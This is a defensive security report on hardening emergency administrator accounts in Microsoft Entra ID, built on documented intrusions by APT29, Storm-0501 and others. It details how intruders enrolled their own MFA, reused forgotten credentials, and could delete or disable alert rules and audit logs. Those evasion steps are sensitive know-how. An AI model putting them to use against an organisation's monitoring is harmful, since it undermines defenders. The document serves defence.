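In August 2022 the security company Mandiant described an account that had never had a second factor, unlike the NGO's account, which had lost one. The intruder was APT29, the group that the NCSC and its partners link to Russia's SVR. Mandiant's attribution rests partly on its work on the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. According to its *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, the company concluded in April 2022 that APT29 was behind those intrusions, as the US government had already said.

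Help Net Security's *How attackers use and abuse Microsoft MFA* gives the details from Douglas Bienstock, an incident response manager at Mandiant. APT29 obtained a list of mailboxes by unknown means and tried to guess their passwords. It succeeded with an account that had been set up but never used. Because the account had no second factor, Entra ID prompted the intruders to enrol one. They did, and then used the account to reach the organisation's VPN.

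The VPN relied on Entra ID for both sign-in and MFA, so it accepted the intruders' device as proof of identity without any fault in the VPN itself. If a central identity service links an account to the wrong person, every system that relies on the service does too. This is particularly serious for an account that can administer the identity service itself.

Duo's news service reported that APT29's attacks that year focused on organisations that influence the foreign policy of NATO countries. In the same attacks, the group turned off an audit feature on some accounts.

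Mandiant recommends that every active account have at least one MFA device enrolled. It also suggests restricting enrolment to trusted locations or devices, or requiring MFA to enrol a new method, so that a password alone is not enough. A new employee who has no second factor yet can enrol with a Temporary Access Pass, a time-limited passcode issued by an administrator.

Some evidence suggests that rules of this kind work against APT29. After getting past a password and MFA, the group has registered its own devices with victims' cloud tenants. Registering a device is different from adding a second factor to an account, but an intruder can exploit either if anyone who has signed in may do it. The NCSC reports cases where enrolment policies blocked the group's access to the tenant. It also advises preventing old devices from enrolling again once nobody needs them.

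### A Global Administrator with no second factor

The account that most resembles a badly kept break-glass account appears in an attack by Storm-0501, Microsoft's name for a criminal group that is after money and has no known link to a government. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the attack on a large company with several subsidiaries, each with its own Active Directory.

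The group already controlled one of those directories when Microsoft's description of the intrusion begins. It studied the cloud tenant through the software that copies accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID, then tried to sign in as several privileged users. MFA and Conditional Access blocked every attempt, although Microsoft thinks the group had valid passwords.

The group then moved through the company's network to a second copying server, which served a different tenant. There it found an account that belonged to no person, held the Global Administrator role, and had no MFA method registered. Entra ID synchronised the account's password from Active Directory, so the group reset the password on the company's own servers and waited for the change to reach the cloud. When the group signed in, Entra ID prompted it to register a second factor, and it registered one it controlled.

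A Conditional Access policy still allowed the account into the Azure portal only from a computer registered with both Active Directory and Entra ID. Microsoft saw failed attempts from several company computers before the group found a server that qualified. The group then had full control of the tenant. It added a trusted domain of its own, which let it sign in as almost any user. It also copied the company's data out of Azure, deleted much of the original and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

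Microsoft recommends that Global Administrator accounts exist only in the cloud and that every privileged user already have an MFA method registered. Either measure would have interrupted this attack. Storage policies that forbid changes to data also helped, because the group could not delete all the protected data.

The account's purpose is unknown, and Microsoft does not describe it as idle. Non-human accounts of this kind often run software, so this one may have been in regular use. It resembles a break-glass account in its role and its lack of a second factor.

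State intruders look for synchronised administrator accounts too. Mandiant reports that APT29 steals credentials for these accounts, including those of Global Administrators, and again recommends keeping privileged accounts in the cloud only. Microsoft has also described a destructive attack involving MERCURY, a group that US Cyber Command has linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Microsoft says MERCURY probably obtained access and passed it to a partner, which carried out the destruction while posing as a criminal gang.

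The attackers extracted the password of an account that the copying software used. The account had the Global Administrator role because the victim had set it up for an older version of the software. It required only a password, so the attackers had no need to register a second factor, and they signed in at the first attempt. They also took over a second Global Administrator account, which did have MFA, by working through a remote session that was already open. Within a few hours they had deleted servers, storage and networks. The copying software's account is the closest state-linked parallel to an emergency account protected only by a password, except that the software was using it all the time.

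### The first person to enrol becomes the owner

The NGO's intruders, APT29 and Storm-0501 obtained passwords in different ways or from different systems, but each then registered their own second factor. The identity service had none on record for the account, so it prompted whoever signed in with the password to set one up. MFA offers no protection during enrolment, because the password is the only evidence of who is enrolling.

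Most accounts pass through this stage quickly. Suppose that Tarn hires 20 people a year and each enrols a phone two days after receiving an account. Together, their accounts spend 40 days a year open to enrolment by anyone with a stolen password. A single account that Tarn creates and forgets for three years adds 1,095 days.

If an intruder registered a second factor on a new employee's account before she did, she would notice when Entra ID asked her for a code from a phone she had never seen. An unused account has nobody signing in who would notice this.

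Intruders can use leftover accounts without enrolling a second factor. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* (2024) describes an unidentified intruder who entered an organisation's network through a former employee's account. Investigators found no indication that the intruder had moved on to the organisation's Azure environment. CISA's first recommendation was to keep removing unneeded accounts, especially privileged ones. Tarn needs its emergency accounts, so it has to close the enrolment gap instead.

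### What a 2026 emergency account would have stopped

An account set up according to Microsoft's current instructions is cloud-only and has a passkey or certificate registered before anyone needs it. The table shows how the intruders' main steps would work against such an account, assuming Tarn has also replaced the account's old password with a random one that nobody recorded.

| Intruder's step | Where it happened | Effect on the 2026 account |
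|---|---|---|
| Guess a weak password | The NGO; APT29's victim | Guessing a long random password is hopeless |
| Reset the password on the company's own server | Storm-0501 | No effect, because the account does not exist there |
| Enrol the first second factor | The NGO; APT29's victim; Storm-0501 | The keys are already registered, so a password alone does not bring an invitation to enrol |
| Cut the connection to the MFA service | The NGO | Entra ID checks the key itself, so there is no separate service to cut off |
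| Find a computer that the rules accept | Storm-0501 | The exclusion removes this obstacle |

The last row shows an advantage for the intruder. Storm-0501 needed several attempts from different computers to satisfy the device rule, and defenders could have noticed each failure. An intruder who could present the emergency account's key, or enrol a new one, would not need those attempts.

The cloud-only requirement also avoids relying on a company's own federation server to confirm MFA. An older version of Microsoft's *Create and manage emergency access accounts* offered federated companies that option. The emergency account's holder signed in with a smartcard through the federation server, which then reported to Entra ID that the user had completed MFA.

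Mandiant has described how APT29 attacks this kind of assurance. The federation server signs its statements with a certificate, and an intruder who steals the certificate's private key can forge statements for any user, including the claim that the user completed MFA. Resetting the user's password doesn't prevent this. If Tarn had chosen the smartcard arrangement, an intruder with the key could have signed in as the emergency account while the card stayed in the safe. Mandiant recommends replacing a stolen certificate twice. A cloud-only account with its own passkey doesn't depend on the certificate.

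### When the key is missing

The protection in the table depends mostly on the registered key. Without it, the 2026 account is about as vulnerable as the one Storm-0501 found, and more so in one respect, because no device rule applies. A thief with the password could register his own key at Microsoft's mandatory MFA prompt.

The simplest way to end up in that position is never to register the key. Tarn might create the accounts in a hurry, plan to register the keys at the first drill, and then postpone the drill. The password would then be the only protection. A long random one would have stopped the guessing at the NGO and at APT29's victim, but it would not stop somebody who had photographed the paper in the safe.

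Routine maintenance can also remove a key. The NGO's account lost its Duo enrolment because it had been idle. Emergency accounts are meant to sit idle, so any rule that removes sign-in methods after months without use will eventually affect Tarn's. Microsoft warns that companies that never test these accounts may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or the accounts are disabled. A disabled account fails in an emergency, but an enabled account that has lost its second factor is more dangerous because an intruder can exploit it. Tarn should therefore exempt its emergency accounts from automatic clean-up of both sign-in methods and the accounts themselves.

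Intruders also deliberately remove a victim's existing MFA methods. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports a campaign from July to September 2026 in which an attacker stole sessions that users had already opened with MFA. At 19 of the organisations, the victim's existing methods had been replaced with a new one within three hours of the attacker's first sign-in. The new method keeps working after a password reset unless somebody removes it.

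@IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 used self-service password reset. The intruders posed as IT staff and persuaded users to approve an MFA request. They then changed the password, deleted the users' sign-in methods and registered an authenticator app on their own device. Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* describes a similar deception that began with a call or text telling employees to update their passkeys. In that case, Microsoft advised requiring phishing-resistant MFA and restricting who may register new methods.

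These victims used their accounts, so they were soon locked out when the intruders deleted their authentication methods. Tarn might not discover a deletion on its emergency account until the next drill. A more careful intruder would leave the old key in place and add his own. In 2022, investigators from the security company Mitiga found a second authenticator app on an account whose owner had noticed only one odd prompt. Tarn's drill would succeed after such an addition, because its own key would still work. Tarn would find the added key only by comparing the registered keys with its written record.

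Recovery from an intrusion can give attackers another opportunity to enrol a device. Mandiant advises victims of APT29 to regain control of their own servers first, and then to change the credentials of affected cloud accounts and cancel existing sessions. It also tells them to remove the MFA devices that the attackers enrolled. A response team that cannot tell which devices those are may delete all of them and let everyone enrol again. Most staff will soon do so, but the emergency accounts are rarely used and could be left without a second factor while an intruder may still hold a working password. The team should therefore register replacement keys for those accounts before it removes the old ones.

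The registration rules that Mandiant and Microsoft recommend would narrow these gaps, but in Entra ID they are usually Conditional Access policies. If Tarn excludes its emergency accounts from every policy, as Microsoft now recommends, it also exempts them from the rule that would stop a stranger enrolling a key. The accounts would also lose other useful blocks, such as the Conditional Access refusals of 1,052 sign-ins from one of the attacker's addresses in the 2026 campaign against 79 organisations. All of those refusals were at four organisations.

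Tarn could make an exception for the emergency accounts and apply only the registration rule to them. That rule does not block sign-in with a key that is already registered, so it adds little risk of a lockout while at least one key still works. If Tarn lost every key, Ines would need another administrator to issue a Temporary Access Pass, and in a real emergency there might not be one. With two keys for each account, kept in different buildings and tested every quarter, that risk is smaller than the risk of leaving enrolment open to anyone who learns the password.

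## Overlooked credentials at Microsoft and Cloudflare, 2023

In November 2023, intruders got into Microsoft and into Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic for other businesses, with credentials that needed no second factor. Microsoft had left an old test account without MFA, and Cloudflare had skipped four credentials when it replaced thousands of others after a breach at a supplier. Neither company described any of these as an emergency credential, but both had lost track of access that still worked. Cloudflare also published what its intruder searched for and read, which is good evidence of how an intruder might look for a break-glass account.

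### From a test account to executives' mail

The intruders at Microsoft were APT29, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that the group gained a foothold in late November 2023 and that Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January. Microsoft told the US financial regulator that it removed the group's access to email accounts on or about 13 January, according to the filings in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The group therefore had access for about seven weeks.

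Midnight Blizzard began by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one. Spraying is usually easy to notice, but Microsoft explained in its guidance for other victims that the group chose a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each, and sent them through home broadband connections. Suppose Tarn raises an alarm after ten failed sign-ins in a day on one account or from one address. An intruder who tries two passwords a day on each of 30 accounts, from 60 different homes, stays well below both limits and still makes 1,800 guesses in a month. MFA works against him even if nobody notices the guessing.

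The intruders compromised an account that had no MFA. It belonged to a separate test tenant and by itself should not have given access to anything valuable, but an old test application connected that tenant to the corporate one, where Microsoft employees have their accounts and mail.

An application's registration in Entra ID stays in the tenant that created it, along with its credentials. In every other tenant that admits the application, a service principal represents it and holds whatever rights that tenant has granted. This lets Tarn use, for example, another company's meeting scheduler without handling the scheduler's password. But anyone who can add a credential to the registration can use the application's rights in all the other tenants.

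Midnight Blizzard took over the test application, which had what Microsoft called "elevated access" to the corporate environment. The group then created more applications and a new corporate user to approve them. It used the test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes, and signed in through them to collect mail. Microsoft says the group reached a very small percentage of its corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The intruders first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

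Microsoft did not explain how the group took over the old application or exactly what the application was allowed to do. In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) tried to work this out. He is a researcher at the security company SpecterOps and helped create BloodHound, a tool that maps who can control what in a network. He reasoned backwards from the mailbox role. Only a few rights let one application give that role to another, and each is equivalent to Global Administrator or can lead there. He thought the most likely was a permission that allows an application to grant itself any other permission without an administrator's consent. If he is right, the group could have controlled the whole corporate tenant but chose to read mail.

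The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Robbins regarded his own analysis as speculative. The analysis depends heavily on one sentence, in which Microsoft wrote that the group used the old application to grant the role. If that wording is exact, the conclusion follows from the way Entra ID assigns permissions. Microsoft has confirmed only that the group read mail and later reached other internal systems.

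Microsoft said that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory company policy would ensure MFA. It declined to tell TechTarget why the account had none, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft*, which also pointed out that Microsoft had described a very similar attack in September 2022. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, wrote on LinkedIn that calling the system "legacy" was a dodge, because it still had production access only weeks earlier. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, a competitor of Microsoft, but he was right about the label, because "test" and "legacy" described what Microsoft's staff had once used the application for, and it still had the rights of a live system.

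### Why an application keeps its rights

Suppose that in 2019 Tomasz set up a test tenant to try a mail-archiving product. He registered an application in the test tenant and, as a Global Administrator of Tarn's real tenant, allowed it to read every mailbox there. The trial ended, and when Tomasz later left, Tarn disabled his account, cancelled his sessions and took back his laptop. The application can still read every mailbox because Tarn granted that right to the application, not to Tomasz.

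Nearly all the controls in the earlier sections act on people. An application cannot complete MFA and often has no formal lifecycle, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities*. The personnel department reports when an employee leaves, but an application has no equivalent departure date, so companies can overlook it unless somebody remembers that it exists.

An intruder can keep his access after he is discovered, because the applications he created have their own credentials and still work if Ines resets the password of the account he first stole. To remove Midnight Blizzard from a tenant, a response team would have to find the malicious applications, the role each one held, the extra user account that approved them, and the old application that started the chain.

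The link between tenants makes the problem worse. Tarn could require a security key from all 300 employees in its real tenant and still admit anyone who guesses the password of one account in the forgotten test tenant, if that account can add a credential to the archiving application. Conditional Access policies that restrict service principals by location or risk would not help, because they cover only single-tenant applications that the company registered in its own tenant. That excludes multitenant applications, such as Microsoft's, which are registered in one tenant and used in another. Microsoft has also begun to extend Conditional Access to identities for AI agents, but its community site describes the controls as very limited compared with those for users and other applications.

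Tarn therefore has to control the rights themselves. Microsoft advises auditing the privileges of every user and application, especially those of identities no longer in use. If an application needs mail access, an administrator can limit it to particular mailboxes. Robbins would start with applications that have high privileges in a company's tenant but belong to another organisation's tenant. At Tarn, that list should be short enough for Ines to record an owner and review date for each application. If Tarn ever adopts the emergency access application that AdminDroid recommends, it should register the application in its production tenant, so that nobody can take control of it through a weak test account.

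### Four credentials out of thousands

The intrusion at Cloudflare began with one at Okta, which sells a sign-in service much like Entra ID. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that from 28 September to 17 October 2023 an intruder had access to files that 134 customers had attached to support cases. The intruder used a service account (an account for software) whose password an Okta employee had saved in a personal Google profile on a work laptop. Okta thinks somebody probably broke into the employee's Google account or personal device.

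Some of the files were HAR files, recordings of browser traffic that help support staff diagnose faults. They can contain session tokens, which prove to a website that a user has already signed in. Anyone who copies a token can continue the session without a password or second factor. The intruder used copied tokens to take over sessions at five customers, including Cloudflare.

Cloudflare noticed the intrusion on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. About two days later, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the response team had contained the attack before the intruders could establish lasting access. Their advice to other Okta customers covered hardware keys, suspicious password resets and new users, but not replacing the tokens and service accounts that software uses.

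The breach exposed thousands of credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admitted in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff left out one service token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. Even if there were only 2,000 credentials, the company replaced 99.8% of them.

| Credential left in place | What it opened | What the intruder did |
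|---|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside software service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian server | Passed through the company's gateway |
| Service account for Smartsheet, a planning application | Administrative access to Jira, the ticket system | Read tickets and the wiki, created a user, installed remote-control software |
| Service account for Bitbucket | Source code | Viewed 120 repositories and packaged 76 of them for copying |
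| Account for an environment on Amazon's cloud | Systems behind Cloudflare's app marketplace | Entered, but found no route to the main network or customer data |

The intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare detected the first attack. He failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta service or its customer dashboard. The next day he got into Jira and the wiki, and on 16 November he created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that he would keep his access if somebody removed the Smartsheet account. He was mostly inactive from 17 to 20 November. On 22 November he installed the remote-control software and tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in use.

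At 15:58 on Thanksgiving Day, 23 November, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes later. The team disabled the Smartsheet account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning. After working with other companies and governments, Cloudflare believes the intruder acted for a state, but it has not named one.

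Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys with confining the intruder to the Atlassian server. They found no evidence that the intruder had reached the global network, customer databases or AI models. Cloudflare still replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all. Staff examined 4,893 systems for traces and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. Cloudflare sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers, who found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare still replaced it. Much of the technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January. The security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

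### What the intruder read

The intruder viewed 36 of 2,059,357 Jira tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages. His wiki searches included "remote access", "secret", "token" and the names of two remote-access programs. The tickets he opened covered topics such as replacing secrets, network access, ways around MFA, and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach. Almost all of the 76 repositories concerned backups, network configuration, remote access and how identity works at Cloudflare.

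Cloudflare's published examples of the intruder's search terms do not include "break-glass" or "emergency", but it is fairly safe to infer that his searches would have found an emergency account. Any page that explains how to get in when normal sign-in fails is likely to mention remote access, tokens or a way around MFA. If Ines had written such a page on Tarn's wiki, those searches would probably have brought it up on the first morning. The tickets about the Okta response may also have been useful to him, because a record of what a company has cleaned up can reveal what it has not. Cloudflare does not say whether these tickets did.

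Counting page views would not have caught the intruder, because a new employee might well read 202 wiki pages in her first two weeks. Tarn does better to keep its emergency procedure, or runbook, off the general wiki and readable only by the people who may use the emergency accounts. It also needs a printed copy beside the keys, since the wiki may depend on the sign-in service that has failed. The general wiki needs one line telling staff whom to call if nobody can sign in.

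The quarterly drill can undo this if Tomasz closes the ticket with "tested second emergency account, key back in the warehouse safe". The account names and key locations belong in the restricted runbook, and the ticket only needs to record that the drill took place. But a runbook that only Ines can find is useless when she is ill, so at some drills a colleague who doesn't normally handle the accounts should have to find and follow it.

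Intruders can use stolen email in the same way. Microsoft (2024) reported on 8 March that Midnight Blizzard was using secrets from stolen messages to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, although in January it had found no evidence that the group had reached source code. Customers and Microsoft had emailed each other some of these secrets. Tarn should never put an emergency credential in a message or attach it to a support case, even when the supplier asks. After the intrusion into its own systems, Cloudflare searched its tickets and code for forgotten secrets and deleted every HAR file from its wiki.

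Tarn could also try to catch intruders who search its wiki by leaving a plausible page there that names an emergency account with no access to anything, similar to the NCSC's canary accounts. Staff who are allowed to use the real accounts would know to ignore this one, so an attempt to sign in to it would need urgent attention.

### Roles, names and exclusion lists

An intruder who cannot find a runbook can search the directory instead. Storm-0501, the criminal group that found a Global Administrator account without MFA, had first listed its victim's users, roles and cloud resources, according to SecurityWeek. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, records that the group made these lists with a mapping tool. Neither SecurityWeek nor MITRE says that the lists led the group to the account it eventually used, but the group very probably used them to choose which accounts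 to try first.

By default, an ordinary employee can read the list of users and the membership of most Entra ID groups. An intruder who had taken over a salesperson's account could therefore identify both of Tarn's emergency accounts from a group called EmergencyAccess. Reading the Conditional Access policies requires an administrative role, though it may be one of the read-only roles that companies give to auditors and outside consultants. Microsoft advises customers to exclude both emergency accounts and service accounts from these policies, so anyone who can read the exclusions can find the names of both.

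Tarn can reduce this risk by giving the group an inconspicuous name, requiring approval each time someone activates a read-only role, and reviewing access when a consultant's contract ends. Copies of the settings need the same care, because many companies keep their cloud settings as text files in a code repository so that they can review changes and rebuild after a disaster. If Tarn kept its Conditional Access policies that way, every programmer with access to the repository could read the exclusions, and so could anyone who had stolen one of their credentials. Cloudflare's intruder targeted repositories of this kind. Keeping the policies in a separate repository with four readers would remove most of the risk, as would keeping policy exports and audit spreadsheets out of shared folders.

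These measures do not hide the accounts from a determined intruder for long. Anyone with enough rights to read sign-in dates can easily spot an administrator's account that is never used and never expires, whatever its name. Concealment may delay the intruder by a few days and make him search more, which gives the defenders more chances to notice him, but they still have to rely on the key in the safe to stop him.

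### Accounts without a second factor

The simplest way for an intruder to find an account without MFA is to enter a correct password and see whether the system requests a second factor. Midnight Blizzard may have already known that the test account lacked MFA, or it may have kept guessing passwords for a short list of accounts until one opened. Microsoft has not said which. Storm-0501's failed attempts on privileged users suggest that it tried accounts until one opened, since it would have had no reason to try the others if it had known which one lacked MFA.

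Entra ID can show an administrator which users have registered which sign-in methods, so Ines can get in minutes the list that an intruder has to assemble by guesswork. She should run it for every tenant Tarn owns, including the test ones, and include accounts that don't belong to a person. A review of employees' phones would miss accounts like the one Storm-0501 used and the one at Microsoft. Tarn can then register a method for each account on the list or disable the account. If it is an emergency account, somebody has either forgotten a step or removed a key, and Ines needs to know which before she registers a new key.

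### Counting emergency credentials in a mass rotation

A mass rotation is the replacement of a large number of credentials at once, often after a supplier is breached. CISA ordered one for US federal agencies after Midnight Blizzard stole their correspondence with Microsoft. CISA's *ED 24-02* required agencies that knew or suspected that the mail had exposed a credential to act on it immediately. By 30 April 2024, they also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, deactivate any of those applications they no longer needed, and review the activity logs.

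The order told agencies to deal with credentials already identified as exposed. Okta's case shows that a list of exposed credentials can be unreliable in the first weeks. Okta's investigators overlooked the intruder's downloads for 14 days because he opened files from a different page, which created a different kind of log entry. They found more stolen files on 19 October, after a delay in receiving logs. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* disclosed that, some time after 3 November, they established that he had also downloaded a report of names and email addresses. A customer that replaced only what Okta had listed on the first day would have had to start again, perhaps twice. CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* reports Okta's statement that it gave customers guidance on rotating credentials on 19 October.

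Cloudflare meant to replace all its stolen credentials but missed four, which it said staff had mistakenly thought were unused. Even unused credentials needed replacing, because a stolen credential works for a thief whether or not its owner uses it. Emergency accounts are most likely to be missed for the same reason. Tarn's emergency credentials really are unused, so anyone who sorts credentials by recent activity will put them at the bottom of the list or leave them off.

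Cloudflare responded differently to the next supplier breach. In August 2025 an intruder stole the text of its customer support cases through Drift, a chatbot that Cloudflare had connected to Salesforce, its customer records system. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, whether or not it had a link to Drift (Cloudflare, 2025). It reconnected each one only with new secrets, which it now replaces weekly. Nobody had to judge which connections were in use, because any that no one asked to restore stayed off. Cloudflare also searched the stolen text for its own access tokens, found 104 and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

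Switching everything off works well for forgotten credentials, because somebody complains if one is still needed. It fails for emergency credentials because nobody uses them day to day. If Ines revoked an unlabelled key that belonged to an emergency account, the mistake could stay hidden until the next drill or outage. Tarn therefore needs an inventory that labels its emergency credentials. For every credential, emergency or not, the inventory should show what it opens, who is responsible for it, which suppliers have ever held a copy, and when Tarn last replaced it. By the end of a rotation, every credential in the inventory should have been either replaced or left alone for a written reason other than "unused".

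A supplier's breach would not normally expose a security key, so Ines can check the registered keys against her written record instead of buying new ones. She should replace the emergency accounts' random passwords, which won't disrupt anyone because nobody knows them. Tarn should also replace any private key it stores as a file, such as the one for an emergency access application, and any credential that has ever passed through a supplier's support system. If the intruder could have read the runbook, Tarn should move the security keys or change the safe combinations.

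She should change the first account, sign in with it from the secure workstation, and change the second only once that has worked. A hurried mistake on both could lock Tarn out in the middle of an intrusion, when Ines may no longer trust her own account.

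## Alerts on emergency sign-ins and how they can miss an intruder

Entra ID lets in anyone who presents the right key for Tarn's emergency account. If a thief has the key, Tarn needs someone to learn of the sign-in quickly and recognize that it is neither a drill nor an emergency. Microsoft publishes instructions for an alert that reports the sign-in but doesn't determine the reason for it. Ines could build it in a morning, and it would catch an intruder who signs in without tampering with the alert. A more careful intruder has several ways around it, and the log it relies on can also fail on its own.

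### From the sign-in to the notice

Tarn first has to send Entra ID's sign-in log to Azure Monitor, an Azure service that collects and searches records. Azure Monitor stores them in a database called a workspace, and the alert can search only the records that have arrived there.

Ines then copies the object ID of each emergency account, which Entra ID assigns when it creates the account. She writes a search that lists every sign-in record containing either ID, with the time, network address and result. Microsoft also offers a version that searches by sign-in name, which is easier to read but stops matching if somebody renames the account. If Tarn replaces a deleted account or adds a third one, somebody has to add the new account's ID to Ines's search.

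Azure Monitor runs the search at the interval Ines chooses and raises an alert if it finds even one record, because nobody should be signing in to the emergency accounts. An alert on ordinary accounts needs a higher threshold because people mistype their passwords every day.

Microsoft's sample search does not filter by result, so it also counts failed sign-ins. This is useful because a failure may mean somebody is trying a stolen password. But anyone who knows the account's name could set off the alert repeatedly by entering wrong passwords. Tarn could send failures to a separate, less urgent rule so that hundreds of them don't hide one successful sign-in.

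Ines marks the alert as severity 0, or critical, and attaches an action group, which lists whom to notify and whether by email, text message, push notification or voice call. When an alert arrives, Microsoft wants the company to preserve the logs and have a review team decide whether the cause was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The team then checks that the person's actions on the account fit that explanation.

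Attic Security's *Emergency Access Account Used*, a security vendor's guide to handling such an alert, recommends checking for new role assignments, newly registered applications and changed security policies. If nobody at the company can account for the sign-in, the guide's first instruction is to change the password. The guide assumes an account with a long password and no MFA. A thief who holds one of Tarn's security keys could keep signing in after a password change, so Ines should disable the account and cancel its sessions first. She can remove the stolen key before re-enabling the account.

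### How long a response takes

The delay between the sign-in and a human decision has five parts: the record reaches the workspace, the next search runs, the notice is sent, somebody reads it, and that person checks what happened. Microsoft's instructions don't state how long the record takes to arrive, and they let the customer choose how often the search runs. The table uses assumed values: records take six minutes to arrive, the search runs every five minutes starting on the hour, and Ines needs 15 minutes to rule out a drill or an emergency.

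| Step | Tuesday afternoon, email | Sunday night, email | Sunday night, voice call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody signs in | 14:00 | 03:00 | 03:00 |
| The record reaches the workspace | 14:06 | 03:06 | 03:06 |
| The next search finds it | 14:10 | 03:10 | 03:10 |
| Azure Monitor sends the notice | 14:11 | 03:11 | 03:11 |
| Ines reads it or answers | 14:25 | Monday 08:30 | 03:20 |
| Ines decides that it is a break-in | 14:40 | Monday 08:45 | 03:35 |
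| Total | 40 minutes | 29 hours 45 minutes | 35 minutes |

Running the search every minute would shorten the average wait by only two minutes. Running it every hour would lengthen the wait to 30 minutes, which is worth avoiding, but whether the alert arrives by email or phone call matters far more. The attackers who worked with MERCURY, the Iranian-linked group, took a few hours to delete their victim's servers and storage. Somebody who acted within 40 minutes could have saved much of it, but by Monday morning there would have been little left. Cloudflare had staff available on the Thanksgiving holiday, and they needed 35 minutes after the alert to disable the first account.

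An intruder who only wants to copy something needs less time. By 14:40 he could have read a lot of mail, so even the fast response would only limit the damage.

Ines should also check how far back each search looks. Suppose each one covers only the previous five minutes. The 14:05 search would run before the record of a 14:00 sign-in arrived, and the 14:10 search would cover only events after 14:05, so the alert would never fire. A search that runs every five minutes and covers the previous hour avoids this, but reports the same sign-in several times.

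### Changes that the alert does not cover

Microsoft tells customers to monitor both the sign-in log and the audit log, which records changes to the tenant, but its sample searches cover only sign-ins. If a customer uses only those searches, an intruder who controls a Privileged Authentication Administrator's account could add his own key to an emergency account without setting off an alarm. The first alert would come when he used the key, and he could wait to do that until a scheduled drill, when staff would expect an alert.

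A second rule, on the audit log, should therefore cover any change to the two accounts, such as a new key or password, a removed role, or the account being disabled or deleted. It should also cover changes to the exclusion group and anything the emergency accounts do. These events should almost never happen between drills, so each can have the same severity as a sign-in. The rule needs to include changes to Conditional Access policies too, but Ines makes some of those herself, so Tarn can give them a lower severity and check them against her list of planned work.

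Someone still has to interpret the records, and the Russian group APT29 tries to make that hard. Computer Weekly's *Cozy Bear targets MS 365 environments with new tactics* describes a Mandiant investigation in which the group had taken over a Global Administrator account and added a credential to an existing application to collect mail. The group also created a certificate whose name matched the application's and gave the application an extra web address. Neither step helped the attack, and Mandiant's Douglas Bienstock thought they were meant to make the changes look legitimate. APT29 also mixes harmless administrative actions with malicious ones, and it works from virtual machines in Azure, so its connections come from Microsoft's network addresses.

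A reviewer who checks whether each record looks normal could easily miss changes like these. For an emergency account, it is better to ask who made the change and why. If nobody at Tarn can answer, an ordinary-looking record is no reassurance.

### Switching the alarm off

Ines needs only the Azure role Monitoring Contributor to create the alert, and anyone else with the role can edit or delete it. Companies may give the role to people who manage servers but not sign-ins.

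Restricting the role helps, but an intruder inside the emergency account can get past the restriction. The security researcher Mollema (2025) points out in *One Token to rule them all* that Global Administrators can grant themselves rights over a company's Azure subscriptions, which hold its Azure resources. Tarn's alert rule is one of those resources. In the timeline above, the search finds the sign-in ten minutes after it happens, and an intruder who removes the rule before then stops the notice from going out. Moving the rule to a different subscription in the same tenant doesn't help, because the intruder can gain rights over that one too.

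He could also leave the rule in place and raise its threshold, or change the phone numbers in the action group. Ines might notice a missing rule, but a rule with the wrong phone number would seem to work until the next drill. Staff can also break the alert by accident. The rule runs its search under an identity that needs permission to read the logs, and someone cleaning up permissions after an employee leaves could remove it. Or Ines could turn the rule off during a drill, to spare her colleagues unnecessary alerts, and forget to turn it back on.

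An intruder can also stop the system from keeping the record. Microsoft's Purview Audit can log the time, network address and program used each time somebody opens a mail item. Computer Weekly reports that APT29 disabled this feature on the accounts whose mail it wanted. Bienstock explained that this left victims with no log showing which mailboxes the group had targeted or when. Mandiant based its inference that the group read the mail on the group's usual targets and what it did just before.

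Tarn could defend against this with a weekly check for users with advanced auditing disabled, similar to the one Mandiant added to its standalone investigation tool. If auditing is off for a mailbox and nobody at Tarn turned it off, Ines should assume that somebody has read the mail in it.

An emailed alert is exposed to the same intruder. APT29 read the mail of Microsoft's security staff for weeks. An intruder who could read Ines's mailbox at Tarn would also see the notice, and at three in the morning he could delete it before she saw it. A push notice to an app that Ines opens with her Tarn account has a similar weakness. Voice calls and text messages don't pass through the tenant, but a mobile network failure stops both, so the action group should include a second channel, such as an email address at a different provider.

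### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Microsoft's drill begins with a notice to security-monitoring staff that a test is under way, which sensibly keeps them from starting a real investigation. The notice also gives them a reason to dismiss the alarm. If staff attribute the alarm to a drill four times a year, they may do the same when an intruder sets it off, and an intruder who has read the drill calendar can sign in on the day of a drill.

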